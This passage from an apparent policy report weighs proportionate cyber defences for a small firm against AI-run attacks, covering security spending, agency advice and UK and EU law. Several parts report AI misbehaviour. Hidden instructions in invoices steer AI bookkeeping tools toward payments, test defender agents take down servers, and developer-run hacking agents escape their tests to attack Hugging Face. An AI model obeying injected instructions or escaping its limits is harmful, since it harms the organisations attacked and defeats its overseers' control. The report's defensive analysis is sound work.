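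Nobody has published a good measure of how much misuse these restrictions prevent. They probably force some attackers to use weaker models, which matters to organisations that have fixed the easy weaknesses. However, a weaker model is usually enough to break in through an exposed login page when someone has reused a password.

Nobody has measured how much defensive work is lost either, but developers acknowledge the problem. Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they might interrupt even work with no obvious connection to security. Attackers and defenders can both switch to an open-weight model when they are refused, but defenders then lose the advantage that the restriction was supposed to give them.

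Vetted access has so far favoured large organisations. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described Glasswing at its launch as limited to "a few major technology companies". In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and estimated that an attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool because small firms run the large companies' software. It also gives big security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks an advantage over smaller competitors that may be the ones serving a 20-person firm. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools, but in June it had roughly 200 partners, at most one in a thousand of that number.

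It looks proportionate to withhold a model for a few months if it builds exploits unusually well, while gradually expanding defenders' access, because most customers lose little by waiting and software makers can use the time to fix flaws. With Fable, a weaker model answers the blocked requests, which reduces the loss further. Uren considers it an "unwinnable battle" to keep dangerous models from bad actors and would rather see governments improve security, but that view goes too far for models with the strongest abilities.

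The case is much weaker for blocking routine defensive work that a free model will do anyway, such as checking a firewall's settings. Blocking it inconveniences the kitchen firm's IT provider but barely slows the firm's attacker. The June export controls look the least proportionate. They took Fable 5 away from every user, most of whom had nothing to do with hacking, because of abilities that Anthropic also found in models already available to attackers.

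## Protective measures a small organisation can justify

Controls on AI models barely slow someone who is breaking into the kitchen firm, so most of its protection has to come from its own equipment and habits. A measure is proportionate if it cuts the firm's expected loss by more than its cost, including the value of staff time. The expected loss is the chance of a break-in during the year multiplied by the damage it would do. If a break-in would cost £20,000 and has a 10% chance, the expected loss is £2,000 a year. A measure that halves the chance saves £1,000 a year, so it is worth taking at £300 but not at £1,500.

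### How much to spend in total

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), the best-known work on this question, showed that under its assumptions a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on security. If the kitchen firm has a 10% yearly chance of losing £20,000, its expected loss is £2,000 and the cap is about £740. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is £6,000 and the cap is about £2,200.

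The 37% follows from diminishing returns. Suppose each extra pound removes the same fraction of whatever risk is left, which is one of the cases Gordon and Loeb considered. If E is the expected loss before any spending, z is the amount spent and k measures how effective each pound is, the firm's total cost is:

C = E × e^(−kz) + z

This is lowest when the last pound spent prevents exactly one pound of loss. The best spend, as a share of the expected loss, is then:

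z / E = ln(kE) / (kE)

Here kE is roughly the loss that the first pound spent prevents. The share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when that pound prevents £2.72 of loss. The table applies the formula to an expected loss of £2,000.

| Loss prevented by the first £1 | Best spend | Expected loss that remains | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | £693 | £1,000 | £307 |
| £2.72 | £736 | £736 | £528 |
| £10 | £461 | £200 | £1,339 |
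| £50 | £156 | £40 | £1,804 |

The 37% is a maximum, and a firm with very effective measures available should spend much less. A firm should spend nothing if the first pound it spends would prevent less than a pound of loss.

The ceiling assumes that spending reduces risk gradually. In 2006 the researcher Jan Willemson constructed a case in which the best amount to spend was 50% of the expected loss. Real measures often have to be bought whole, which can also justify spending above the ceiling. A £900 purchase that cut the expected loss from £2,000 to £500 would exceed the £740 ceiling and still leave the firm £600 better off. When the ceiling conflicts with a direct comparison of savings and cost, the comparison should take priority.

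Expected loss is a worse guide to spending when one breach would close the firm. A 1% chance of losing £200,000 and a 10% chance of losing £20,000 both have an expected loss of £2,000, but a firm with £60,000 in the bank would survive only the smaller loss. Its owner can reasonably pay more than £2,000 to avoid the larger loss, for the same reason that people insure their houses. The calculation also leaves out harm to customers unless the owner chooses to count it.

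Nobody knows the right probability for a particular firm either. The 10% and 30% figures are illustrations, and the true figure may be changing. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC now considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. An owner can partly deal with this uncertainty by trying both figures, because a measure that pays for itself at both is easy to justify.

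### Seven measures in order

The costs below are rough estimates for a 20-person firm, based on assumed rates of £60 an hour for an outside technician and £20 an hour for staff time.

| Measure | Stage it interrupts | First-year cost | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take administration pages off the internet | Finding the firm, getting in | £60 | Try to open the page from a phone that isn't on the office Wi-Fi |
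| Require a second login factor | Getting in | £220 | Try to log in on a new device with only the password |
| Update exposed systems quickly | Getting in, gaining privileges | £180 | Compare the installed version with the maker's latest |
| Remove reused passwords | Getting in, gaining privileges, spreading | £120 | Try the firewall's password on the server |
| Keep a backup that an intruder cannot alter | Making money | £420 | Restore a folder, then try to delete a test backup from the server |
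| Turn on logs and alerts | Every stage after getting in | £120 | Create a test administrator account and see who gets an alert |
| Prepare a response plan | Any stage, by limiting the damage | £140 | Rehearse a day without the server |

The first four measures cost £580 together, which fits under the £740 cap, but all seven cost £1,260, which fits only under the higher cap. Later years should be cheaper because much of the work is initial setup.

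If the firm closes its firewall's administration page to the internet, scans like the one that found the FortiGate victims will no longer find it. The contractor can visit the office or connect through a VPN, an encrypted link into the office network. The FBI likewise advises making the controls of network equipment and backup systems reachable only from trusted networks or private connections. KBY Technologies suggests listing everything reachable from the internet, with a named owner for each item. At a firm this size, the list might have four entries.

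Staff need to log in from home, so the remote login page has to stay on the internet. A second factor protects it if an intruder has the password. The firm should add a second factor first to remote access, administrator accounts, the backup account and email. Email is on the list because an intruder with access to someone's email can often reset their other passwords. The NCSC prefers passkeys, which are login keys that are stored on a phone or computer and work only with the genuine site. CISA recommends removing older login methods, some of which accept a password alone.

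The evidence for multifactor authentication is unusually strong. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that a second factor cut the risk of account takeover by about 99%, and by almost as much for accounts whose passwords had leaked. People who turn on a second factor may be more careful in other ways, which would inflate the estimate, but even half that effect would easily justify spending £220.

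A second factor may not help if the firewall's software has a flaw, so updates come next. The NCSC wants organisations to update internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". A firm without IT staff can do that only by letting the equipment update itself. In May the NCSC recommended automatic updates wherever possible, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*.

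Automatic updates occasionally break something. Losing the kitchen firm's remote access for half a day every other year would be annoying but much cheaper than a break-in. The decision is harder for the server because a bad update could stop the accounts software, so the firm might let it update at weekends, after a backup. Equipment that no longer gets updates needs replacing, and the £180 doesn't cover that. If nobody can scan, update or monitor an exposed system, the NCSC advises the firm to assume, until it replaces the system, that an intruder may already be inside.

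Changing the password that the firewall and server share takes ten minutes and should happen immediately. The rest of the £120 pays for setting up a password manager, a program that creates and stores a different password for each account. Many web browsers include one free. The technician should also give the office manager an ordinary account for daily work and keep the administrator account for changes to the system.

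The FBI's December notice helps explain why such a dull fix ranks so high. AI-run attacks quickly combine several minor weaknesses to gain administrator control, so the bureau recommends fixing the weaknesses that lead to important data, rather than working down a generic list by severity. A shared password might not look severe on such a list, but at the kitchen firm an attacker could use it to get from the internet to every customer's file.

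A backup is safer than the firm's attached drive if it uses a separate login and keeps old copies that nobody can change or erase for a fixed period, even with the server's administrator password. The £420 estimate is based on an online service at £25 a month and two hours of setup. Two external drives, with one always unplugged and away from the office, would be cheaper but depend on someone remembering to swap them. Either kind of backup gives the firm less reason to pay an intruder to unscramble its files, but doesn't help if the intruder threatens to publish them.

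Whether the backup saves more than it costs depends on how far the earlier measures have already reduced the expected loss. Suppose the first four cut it by 70%, and the backup would halve the rest. At a 10% chance of a break-in, £600 of expected loss remains and the backup saves £300, less than it costs. At 30%, it saves £900. But a backup also protects against fire, theft and failed drives, so it is probably justified in both cases.

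Logs and alerts are harder to justify on these figures. Logs mainly help after an attack. To limit the damage during one, the firm also needs alerts sent to somebody's phone for a few serious events, such as a new administrator account or a disabled security program. CISA lists disabled security tools and sudden bursts of activity among the signs of an AI-run intrusion. It also wants organisations to keep their logs on a separate system, because an intruder who controls the server could erase any logs stored there.

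The response plan can fit on one page, and it has to be printed because the firm might not be able to open its files. It should list who may disconnect the server, who does so when that person is away, and the phone numbers of the technician, the bank and the insurer. It should also tell staff not to wipe an affected machine before someone has preserved the evidence.

Alerts and the plan together cost £260. If the earlier measures leave £900 of expected loss, these two must prevent 29% of it to cover their cost, which seems achievable. If only £300 is left, the required share rises to 87%, which doesn't seem achievable. A firm that would struggle to survive a bad breach should adopt both anyway.

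### Evidence from Cyber Essentials

The Cyber Essentials certificate covers five areas, which overlap heavily with the first four measures. In 2015 Jose Such and colleagues at Lancaster University studied how the scheme's controls would affect 200 known flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet with ready-made tools. The controls fully or partly dealt with nearly all of them.

That evidence supports using basic controls against current attack frameworks, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would perform against a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which can find undocumented routes. The researchers also assumed the controls were properly in place, but a real firm may have a certificate and still have forgotten to protect a machine.

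The most quoted figure is the British government's statement that organisations with Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Taken at face value, that would cut the kitchen firm's expected loss from £2,000 to £160. But the comparison is observational, and firms that choose to get a certificate probably differ in other ways from those that don't.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the certificate has no effect on claims, and careful firms claim in 1% of years while careless ones claim in 5%. If every certified firm is careful and 80% of the others are careless, uncertified firms claim in 4.2% of years on average. Certified firms would then make 76% fewer claims than uncertified ones.

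For selection alone to produce the full 92% with the same mix of firms, careless firms would have to claim about 15 times as often as careful ones. That gap is so large that the controls probably have some real effect. Much of what makes a firm "careful" may also be that it already updates its machines and uses good passwords, in which case the figure is decent evidence for the controls but poor evidence for the certificate. Selection could also work the other way, if firms get certified because they hold data that attackers want.

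A better test would be to offer free certification to a random half of a large group of firms and compare the two halves' claims over the next few years. Comparing the same firms' claims before and after certification would be cheaper, but firms that seek certification just after a breach would make the scheme look more effective than it is.

The kitchen firm can act without knowing the true effect. The first four measures cost £580, so they pay for themselves if they reduce the lower expected loss of £2,000 by at least 29%. The certificate adds a few hundred pounds, which is worth spending mainly if the firm wouldn't otherwise finish the work, or if a customer such as the housebuilder asks for it.

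Cyber Essentials allows 14 days to install important security updates, while the NCSC now asks for internet-facing systems to be updated within hours. So a certified firm can still be exposed for two weeks after a fix comes out.

### What the NCSC, CISA and the FBI recommend

Between 24 November and 5 December 2026, these agencies published several sets of advice about AI-run attacks. They agree that familiar defences still work. In its post of 24 November, which was mostly about attacks already happening, the NCSC asked organisations whether their defences would hold up against an attacker who, as Martin quotes it, "never gets tired of asking".

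A week later, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC addressed a more urgent warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, to organisations of every kind. According to KBY Technologies, the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or a more demanding government framework. Its priorities, in order, were to reduce what can be reached from the internet, take outdated systems offline and strengthen everything else.

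CISA's alert of 30 November covers the widest range of measures, including central logging and practice in collecting evidence. The FBI puts more weight on speed. *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026) describes a campaign that the bureau launched the same day, open to organisations from small businesses to the largest banks. The FBI asks them to decide in advance who can act in an emergency and which protections may take effect automatically.

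| Advice | Given by | Can a firm without IT staff follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Take unneeded systems off the internet | NCSC, CISA, FBI | Yes, with an hour or two of outside help |
| Update exposed systems quickly | NCSC, CISA | Yes, if updates are automatic |
| Use passkeys or another login method that resists phishing | NCSC, CISA | Yes, for most online services |
| Have people monitor logs on a separate system | CISA | Only through a provider |
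| Cut off stolen accounts and affected machines automatically | FBI | Partly, where a product has this built in |
| Name the people who may disconnect systems | CISA, FBI | Yes |
| Give software short-lived access keys instead of permanent ones | FBI | Rarely, but it can ask its suppliers |
| Run automated attacks against the organisation's own network | FBI | No |
| Require human approval before certain AI tools make payments | FBI | Yes |

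The NCSC wants updates installed within hours, but the Countershift campaign tells organisations to check updates first and be ready to remove a harmful one. Waiting is risky, but so is installing immediately, because attackers sometimes hide malicious code in updates. A bank can test an update on a few machines before installing it everywhere. The kitchen firm has no way to judge an update, so checking would mostly cause delay. It should install updates from established makers automatically and use fewer programs, so that it has fewer suppliers to trust.

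The automatic containment that the FBI recommends suits the kitchen firm. An attack can be over within hours, so an alert sent at 2 a.m. may be useless by the time someone reads it in the morning. The drawback is false alarms. If the software wrongly locks one employee's account for an hour, the firm loses about £20 of work. Disconnecting the server during the day stops 20 people from working, which costs about £400 an hour, but at night it costs almost nothing. The firm could let the software disconnect the server outside working hours and require a person to approve it during the day.

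Organisations that provide essential services have a harder choice, because an automatic response to an alert could itself cause an outage. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes someone at a small water utility who gets an alert in the middle of the night and has to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply.

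An attacker can hide instructions in an invoice, and an AI tool that reads it may follow them. The FBI therefore wants an organisation's own AI tools that read outside material, such as emails and invoices, to be unable to make payments, alter records or change settings until a person approves. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the payment advice as human sign-off for payments, but the FBI's notice applies only to these tools.

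If the kitchen firm uses an AI bookkeeping tool, the tool can read invoices and prepare payments, but the office manager should have to approve each one in the bank's own app. The tool should have no login that lets it send money, because a hidden instruction could override an instruction to ask first. Approving the payments takes a few minutes a week. A person could still be fooled by a false invoice, so the manager should also phone the supplier, on a number the firm already has, before paying into a new bank account.

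### What is usually out of proportion

A round-the-clock security team is the clearest example. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people once holidays and illness are included. At £40,000 each, that is £200,000 a year, which is unrealistic for a 20-person firm with an expected loss of £2,000 to £6,000. John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills, told Zurier that organisations need to "staff up now" and that he expected pay for experienced specialists to rise. Roy Katmor, head of Orchid Security, thought hiring more people would not be enough against automated attacks.

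AI agents that defend a network look more affordable, but may still be too expensive for the kitchen firm. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a defending agent cost $1 to $6 per session. If $6 bought 12 hours of protection, continuous cover would cost about $4,400 a year, already more than the firm's whole budget at the higher risk. Supervision is the bigger problem, because the firm has nobody who could fix an agent's mistakes. In those experiments, one defender made every server unreachable and another locked itself out of its own machine. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, does not think autonomous defence is mature enough to rely on.

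Most of the people Zurier interviewed work for companies that sell security products, so their enthusiasm for more spending deserves some scepticism. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security criticised the industry for presenting AI tools as the only answer to AI attacks and recommended stricter login controls instead. His company sells password management, but his advice agrees with CISA's and costs little to follow.

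A professional test attack is usually premature too. It can cost several thousand pounds, and at the kitchen firm it would mostly find the open page, the shared password and the missing updates. A test makes more sense after the firm has fixed these problems, if its data is valuable enough to justify the price.

### When to pay for a managed service

A provider can monitor many firms at once and share the cost of night shifts among them. Suppose this service costs £10 a month for each of 20 machines, or £2,400 a year. If the first five measures have cut the kitchen firm's expected loss from £6,000 to £900, the service would cost more than it saved even if it stopped every remaining attack. An accountancy practice of the same size that holds clients' tax records would lose £200,000 in a breach. With the same 30% chance and the same basic measures, its expected loss would be £9,000, so the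 service is worth buying if it prevents more than 27% of that loss.

The kitchen firm may get more from a simpler kind of managed service: moving its drawings and accounts from the server to established online services. The providers install the updates and keep the underlying machines secure, but the firm still has to control who can log in and keep its own backup. The move is most attractive when the server is due for replacement, because the firm can put the money it would have spent on a new one towards the subscription.

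Paying someone else is also the better choice when nobody at the firm has the time or confidence to do the checks in the table. Most firms of this size already pay an outside company for security, so changing the contract may be the useful step. The contract should state how quickly the provider installs updates, who responds to alerts at night, and whether that person may disconnect a machine without asking. The firm can ask for proof, such as a monthly list of overdue updates and the result of a test restore.

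Attackers can get in through a provider's access, as the attack through ConnectWise showed. The provider's staff should use a second factor and have access only to the systems they look after. The firm should also keep its own administrator login, written down and locked away, so it can remove the provider's access if the provider is attacked.

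## What suppliers and governments can do for organisations that cannot protect themselves

A technician could close the kitchen firm's administration page in an hour, but somebody has to ask for the work, and the office manager doesn't know the page is open. DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the official assessment of a planned British law, concludes that guidance and voluntary schemes are not enough. It cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of businesses called cyber security a high priority, but only 49% had done anything in the past year to identify their risks. In the same survey, 12% knew of Cyber Essentials or the NCSC's *10 Steps* guidance.

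Better advertising might raise the 12%, but it would not give the kitchen firm control over the products it relies on. The firm can't inspect the code in its firewall or decide how long the maker will issue updates. It also can't easily tell before buying which firewall is safer, so a maker that spends more on security may struggle to charge more for it. In *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who wrote in 2025 that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that the commercial incentives were too weak.

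Firms also don't bear all the harm a breach causes. In 2024 ransomware hit a supplier to the National Health Service, and hospitals postponed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures. Patients bore much of that harm, and their share never appeared in the supplier's accounts. A former head of the NCSC told Computer Weekly that companies "by and large, try to behave rationally". If so, advice will persuade owners to protect their own firms but do much less to protect everyone else.

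### Safer defaults and automatic updates

Many small firms keep the settings a product arrives with, so safe default settings protect later buyers, including those who have never read any guidance. A maker could ship a firewall whose administration page can't be reached from the internet, and make the installer set a new password and a second login factor before the firewall will work. The kitchen firm's contractor could still have exposed the page to the internet, but only by changing the setting on purpose.

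The best evidence concerns logins. Microsoft reported in 2022 that organisations using its security defaults, which include a second login factor, suffered 80% less compromise than its business customers overall. Microsoft had switched the defaults on for new customers since 2019, so many of these organisations never chose them. This makes self-selection less of a problem than in the Cyber Essentials figures, although new customers may have fewer old systems to protect.

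In *Why Silent Updates Boost Web Browser Security*, Duebendorfer and Frei (2009) compared how quickly people moved to new versions of their browsers. Three weeks after a release, 97% of Chrome users had the new version, which installed itself, compared with 85% of Firefox users, who were asked first, and 24% of Opera users, who had to do more of the work themselves. Duebendorfer worked for Google, which makes Chrome, and the study measured installation rather than break-ins. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain except by how the updates were delivered.

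Makers pay for this work and pass the cost on to buyers, adding a small amount to the price of each product. The main danger is that one mistake reaches everybody. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Makers can limit the damage by sending each update to a small share of machines first. If CrowdStrike had stopped after 1% of those machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. Better defaults on new products do not help the kitchen firm's four-year-old firewall unless the maker changes the old settings through an update and accepts complaints from customers who relied on them.

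### Warnings from public scanning

Criminals find the kitchen firm by scanning the internet, and a government can run the same scan. The NCSC already checks internet-connected devices in Britain and alerts their owners through two free, taxpayer-funded services. Organisations register their internet addresses with Early Warning, while Proactive Notifications contacts owners who haven't registered. The October 2026 budget added £70 million for a new NCSC centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across infrastructure and the wider economy. Martin notes that the budget included no explanation of how this would differ from the existing scans.

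In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 warnings about devices with flaws that ransomware gangs were known to use. The owners of 852 of those devices, or 49%, then updated them, protected them in another way or took them offline. Some would have done so anyway, but CISA had no comparison group to show how many. In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Frank Li and colleagues had a comparison group because they chose at random which owners to warn. The most effective version, a detailed message sent directly to the owner, led an extra 11 in every 100 contacts to act, though most still did nothing.

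Emailing warnings is worthwhile even when only 11 in 100 firms act on them. If each firm that acts avoids £1,000 of expected loss, the average warning is worth £110 and costs almost nothing to send. The return is much lower if somebody has to telephone every owner, though a call might persuade more of them to act.

A genuine warning can look like a scam, especially if it tells the owner to change a password. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports a survey in which 46% of British adults had questioned whether a message was genuine. Exclaimer, an email company with an interest in the subject, published the survey. A warning should therefore give the owner a way to check it independently, such as a notice on the NCSC's website.

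Scanning also finds an internet address, not the organisation's name, so the kitchen firm's broadband provider may have to forward the message. The scan would show the open page and perhaps the missing updates, but not the reused password or the backup drive attached to the server. The NCSC would have to guard the results well, because they would amount to a list of Britain's easiest targets.

### Duties on managed service providers

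A managed service provider runs other organisations' IT under an ongoing contract, usually by connecting to their systems. An intruder who takes over one provider can reach many customers. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) cites a 2024 attack in which hackers accessed the Ministry of Defence's payroll through a provider and put the data of about 270,000 service personnel and veterans at risk.

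The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require medium and large providers to take proportionate security measures and report serious incidents to the Information Commission, the data protection regulator. They would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72, and then tell the customers who were likely harmed. The fastest attacks with ARTEX took under three hours to gain privileged access, so a warning to customers would usually arrive too late to stop an intrusion. It could still help the kitchen firm change its passwords before anyone used them again.

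Providers with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover of up to €10 million would be exempt, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. CyberSmart's *The latest updates on the UK government’s Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025) cites government figures of 11,492 providers, of which about 3,200 are small and 6,600 are micro-businesses, so the exemption would cover around 85% of them. Larger providers have more customers each, so the share of customers without protection must be lower, but a 20-person firm may well hire a local five-person provider.

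Regulators could bring a small provider under the rules by naming it a critical supplier, but that power is meant for the supply chains of essential and digital services, which do not include firms such as kitchen fitters. The firm's contractor would probably also fall outside the rules because the Bill does not cover companies that install a system and then stop managing it.

The providers would pay for compliance and presumably raise their fees, and regulators would recover more of their costs from the companies they oversee. Full compliance might be too much for a five-person provider. Such a provider could instead be required only to use a second factor on every remote connection and a different password for each customer. This would cost it little and deal with the most obvious ways an intruder could move from one customer to the next.

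There is little evidence that such duties prevent break-ins. Britain's existing rules, which date from 2018 and cover essential services and some digital ones, produced only 13 incident reports in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021. DSIT attributes the low numbers to an overly narrow definition of a reportable incident, which the Bill would widen. Enforcement could also be weak. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a House of Lords committee urged ministers in November to extend the rules to more organisations and give regulators enough resources to enforce them.

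### Paying for the basic work

A government can also pay a technician to do the work. The NCSC has funded about 20 hours of expert help for some small organisations in sectors it considered at risk. No published trial appears to have measured whether this reduces break-ins, so the case for it depends mostly on the evidence for the security measures the technician puts in place.

Such help could be affordable on a large scale. Closing exposed pages, adding a second login factor, updating systems and replacing reused passwords would cost the kitchen firm an estimated £580. At that price, doing the same for all of Britain's roughly 220,000 firms with 10 to 49 staff would cost about £128 million, less than the £154 million that the October budget set aside for cyber defences. The comparison is rough, and there might not be enough technicians to do the work quickly.

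Some of the money would go to firms that would have paid for the work themselves, and other firms might stop maintaining their systems after the technician left. A smaller programme could start with firms whose customers or partners would suffer most from a break-in. Sometimes a private company has enough reason to pay. The national housebuilder, for instance, could offer its suppliers a free check before giving them a login to its ordering system.

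### What the law requires and when

The main laws mostly place duties on large providers or product makers. The table shows the status of these laws on 5 December 2026.

| Law | Status | Who has duties | Effect on the kitchen firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Adopted; main duties apply from December 2027 | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Indirect, when it buys new equipment that is also sold in the EU |
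| EU product liability rules | Member states must adopt them by December 2026 | Makers of products, now including software | None in Britain |
| UK product security law for consumer devices | In force since 2024 | Makers of consumer smart devices | Little, because its firewall is business equipment |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Still before Parliament | Larger IT providers, data centres and some critical suppliers | Only if it uses a provider the Bill covers |

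The EU Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring safer defaults. From 11 September 2026, makers must report flaws that attackers are actively using. From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings and receive security updates, automatically where suitable. Regulators can fine a maker up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms that only use the products have no new duties. The Act does not cover sales in Britain, but makers have little reason to design less secure products just for British buyers.

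The British Bill was not yet law in early December. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. The main duties also need secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. SC Media UK's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* quotes the security company NCC Group as expecting the rules to be fully in force by 2028 or 2029. The same article expected the Bill to pass in late 2027, which now looks too late, so the duties could arrive sooner.

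An amendment of 19 October would help the government investigate how cyber incidents involving AI happen. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it too depends on secondary legislation and consultation.

The Bill places no general duty on software makers. The British government plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for breaches that insecure products cause. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is consulting until 14 January 2027 on treating software and AI as products under a 1987 consumer law. The new EU rules already treat them as products. They impose strict liability, meaning that a maker pays for harm from a defect even if it took care, and they count missing security updates as a possible defect. But the EU rules compensate only individuals, so similar rules in Britain might help the kitchen firm's customers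 without covering the firm's own losses.

Making software companies liable for insecure products would require a definition of "insecure", which is a harder problem than the companies' objection that liability would stifle innovation. AI tools are finding flaws in nearly all large programs, and a company that had to pay for every one might stop selling to small customers. Failing to fix a known flaw and shipping every unit with the same password are easier to define. A law limited to such failures would still cover much of what attackers currently exploit.

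All of this is slow compared with the timetable that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave in June 2026. The alliance warned that AI would fundamentally change both attack and defence, and Martin quotes it as saying "not years, it is months." The results from Zero Energy in December fit that forecast for attackers' capabilities, though the alliance did not specify how much damage to expect. The short timetable is a good reason to begin with measures that need no new law, such as more warnings, safer defaults and paid help, while Parliament finishes the rest.

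### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

In September Dave Chismon argued in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI agents as freely as attackers can. Martin explains that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt may do the attacker little harm. A defender's agent often has no such signal, and it acts on systems that people are using. A firewall rule that keeps an intruder out might also block customers' orders. Since a mistake can do as much damage as an attack, Chismon wants a person to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

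Yet in its annual report, published six weeks later, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own the network, can monitor and change it, and decide what counts as normal behaviour on it. Some evidence supports this view. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than 1,000 flaws in its core in one month. A four-week government pilot called Project DROMOS did well enough for officials to extend it to live systems, where frontier AI found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical.

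The two views are easier to reconcile if we treat finding a flaw and repairing a working system as separate jobs. Finding flaws gives an agent the clear signal that Chismon describes, so AI can do it well for either side, and the owner has the advantage of seeing the code. His objection applies mainly to repair. He suggests judging an automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Locking one employee's account overnight scores well on all five, but changing the settings on the kitchen firm's only server does not.

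The government is also funding defensive agents through a project called Cyber Shield, whose first phase has £60 million. The NCSC will provide a platform on which companies and open-source developers can build agents to detect and block attacks. Computer Weekly describes a longer-term vision in which some agents look for weaknesses and others defend against them, without necessarily needing a person to intervene. Chismon considers making such actions safe an unsolved problem, so small firms shouldn't postpone basic security in the hope that Cyber Shield will protect them.

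Record patching does not settle the dispute either, because a fix protects a firm only after somebody installs it. Suppose makers publish r serious fixes a day for a firm's software, and the firm takes d days to install each one. The average number of published fixes it is missing at any time is:

N = r × d

A firm that receives two fixes a month and takes 43 days to install each one, the median delay in Verizon's study, is missing about three fixes at any time. If AI triples the number of fixes and the firm is no faster, it will be missing almost nine. It would have to cut the delay to about 14 days to get back to three. With automatic updates that take a day, it would be missing an average of 0.2, even with three times as many fixes.

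Attackers can also study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Searching for flaws can therefore make a firm that updates automatically safer while putting the kitchen firm at greater risk.

### When a developer's own agents attack

Safer products and better providers also offer some protection against attacks that no criminal ordered, like the one on Hugging Face in July. But the developer running the AI agents is usually much better placed to prevent these attacks. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack. The Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable.

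There is reason to think OpenAI could have foreseen the harm, because it had set the agents hacking tasks, some of them impossible to solve within the rules. In OpenAI's favour, the agents could not have escaped without a previously unknown flaw. Much may depend on how precisely a developer has to foresee the harm, since it is much easier to predict that a hacking agent might escape than to predict which flaw it will use.

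The economic argument for holding developers liable is fairly strong, because a developer can isolate its tests far more cheaply than every organisation on the internet can prepare for an escaped agent. However, developers may look less hard for incidents if each discovery could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching its own records, and outsiders might never have connected them with its models. A law could reduce this risk by requiring developers to keep records and report incidents, with lower penalties for those that report promptly.

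Developers do not always run the tests themselves, so a rule that applied only to them would not cover cases like AISI's July tests. It also would not settle what a developer owes when a criminal misuses its model, which is a different question from the one in the California case.

The kitchen firm keeps no logs, so it could hardly prove a claim even if it had a clear right to compensation. A duty on developers and testers to notify any organisation their agents have broken into would help the firm more than a right to sue.
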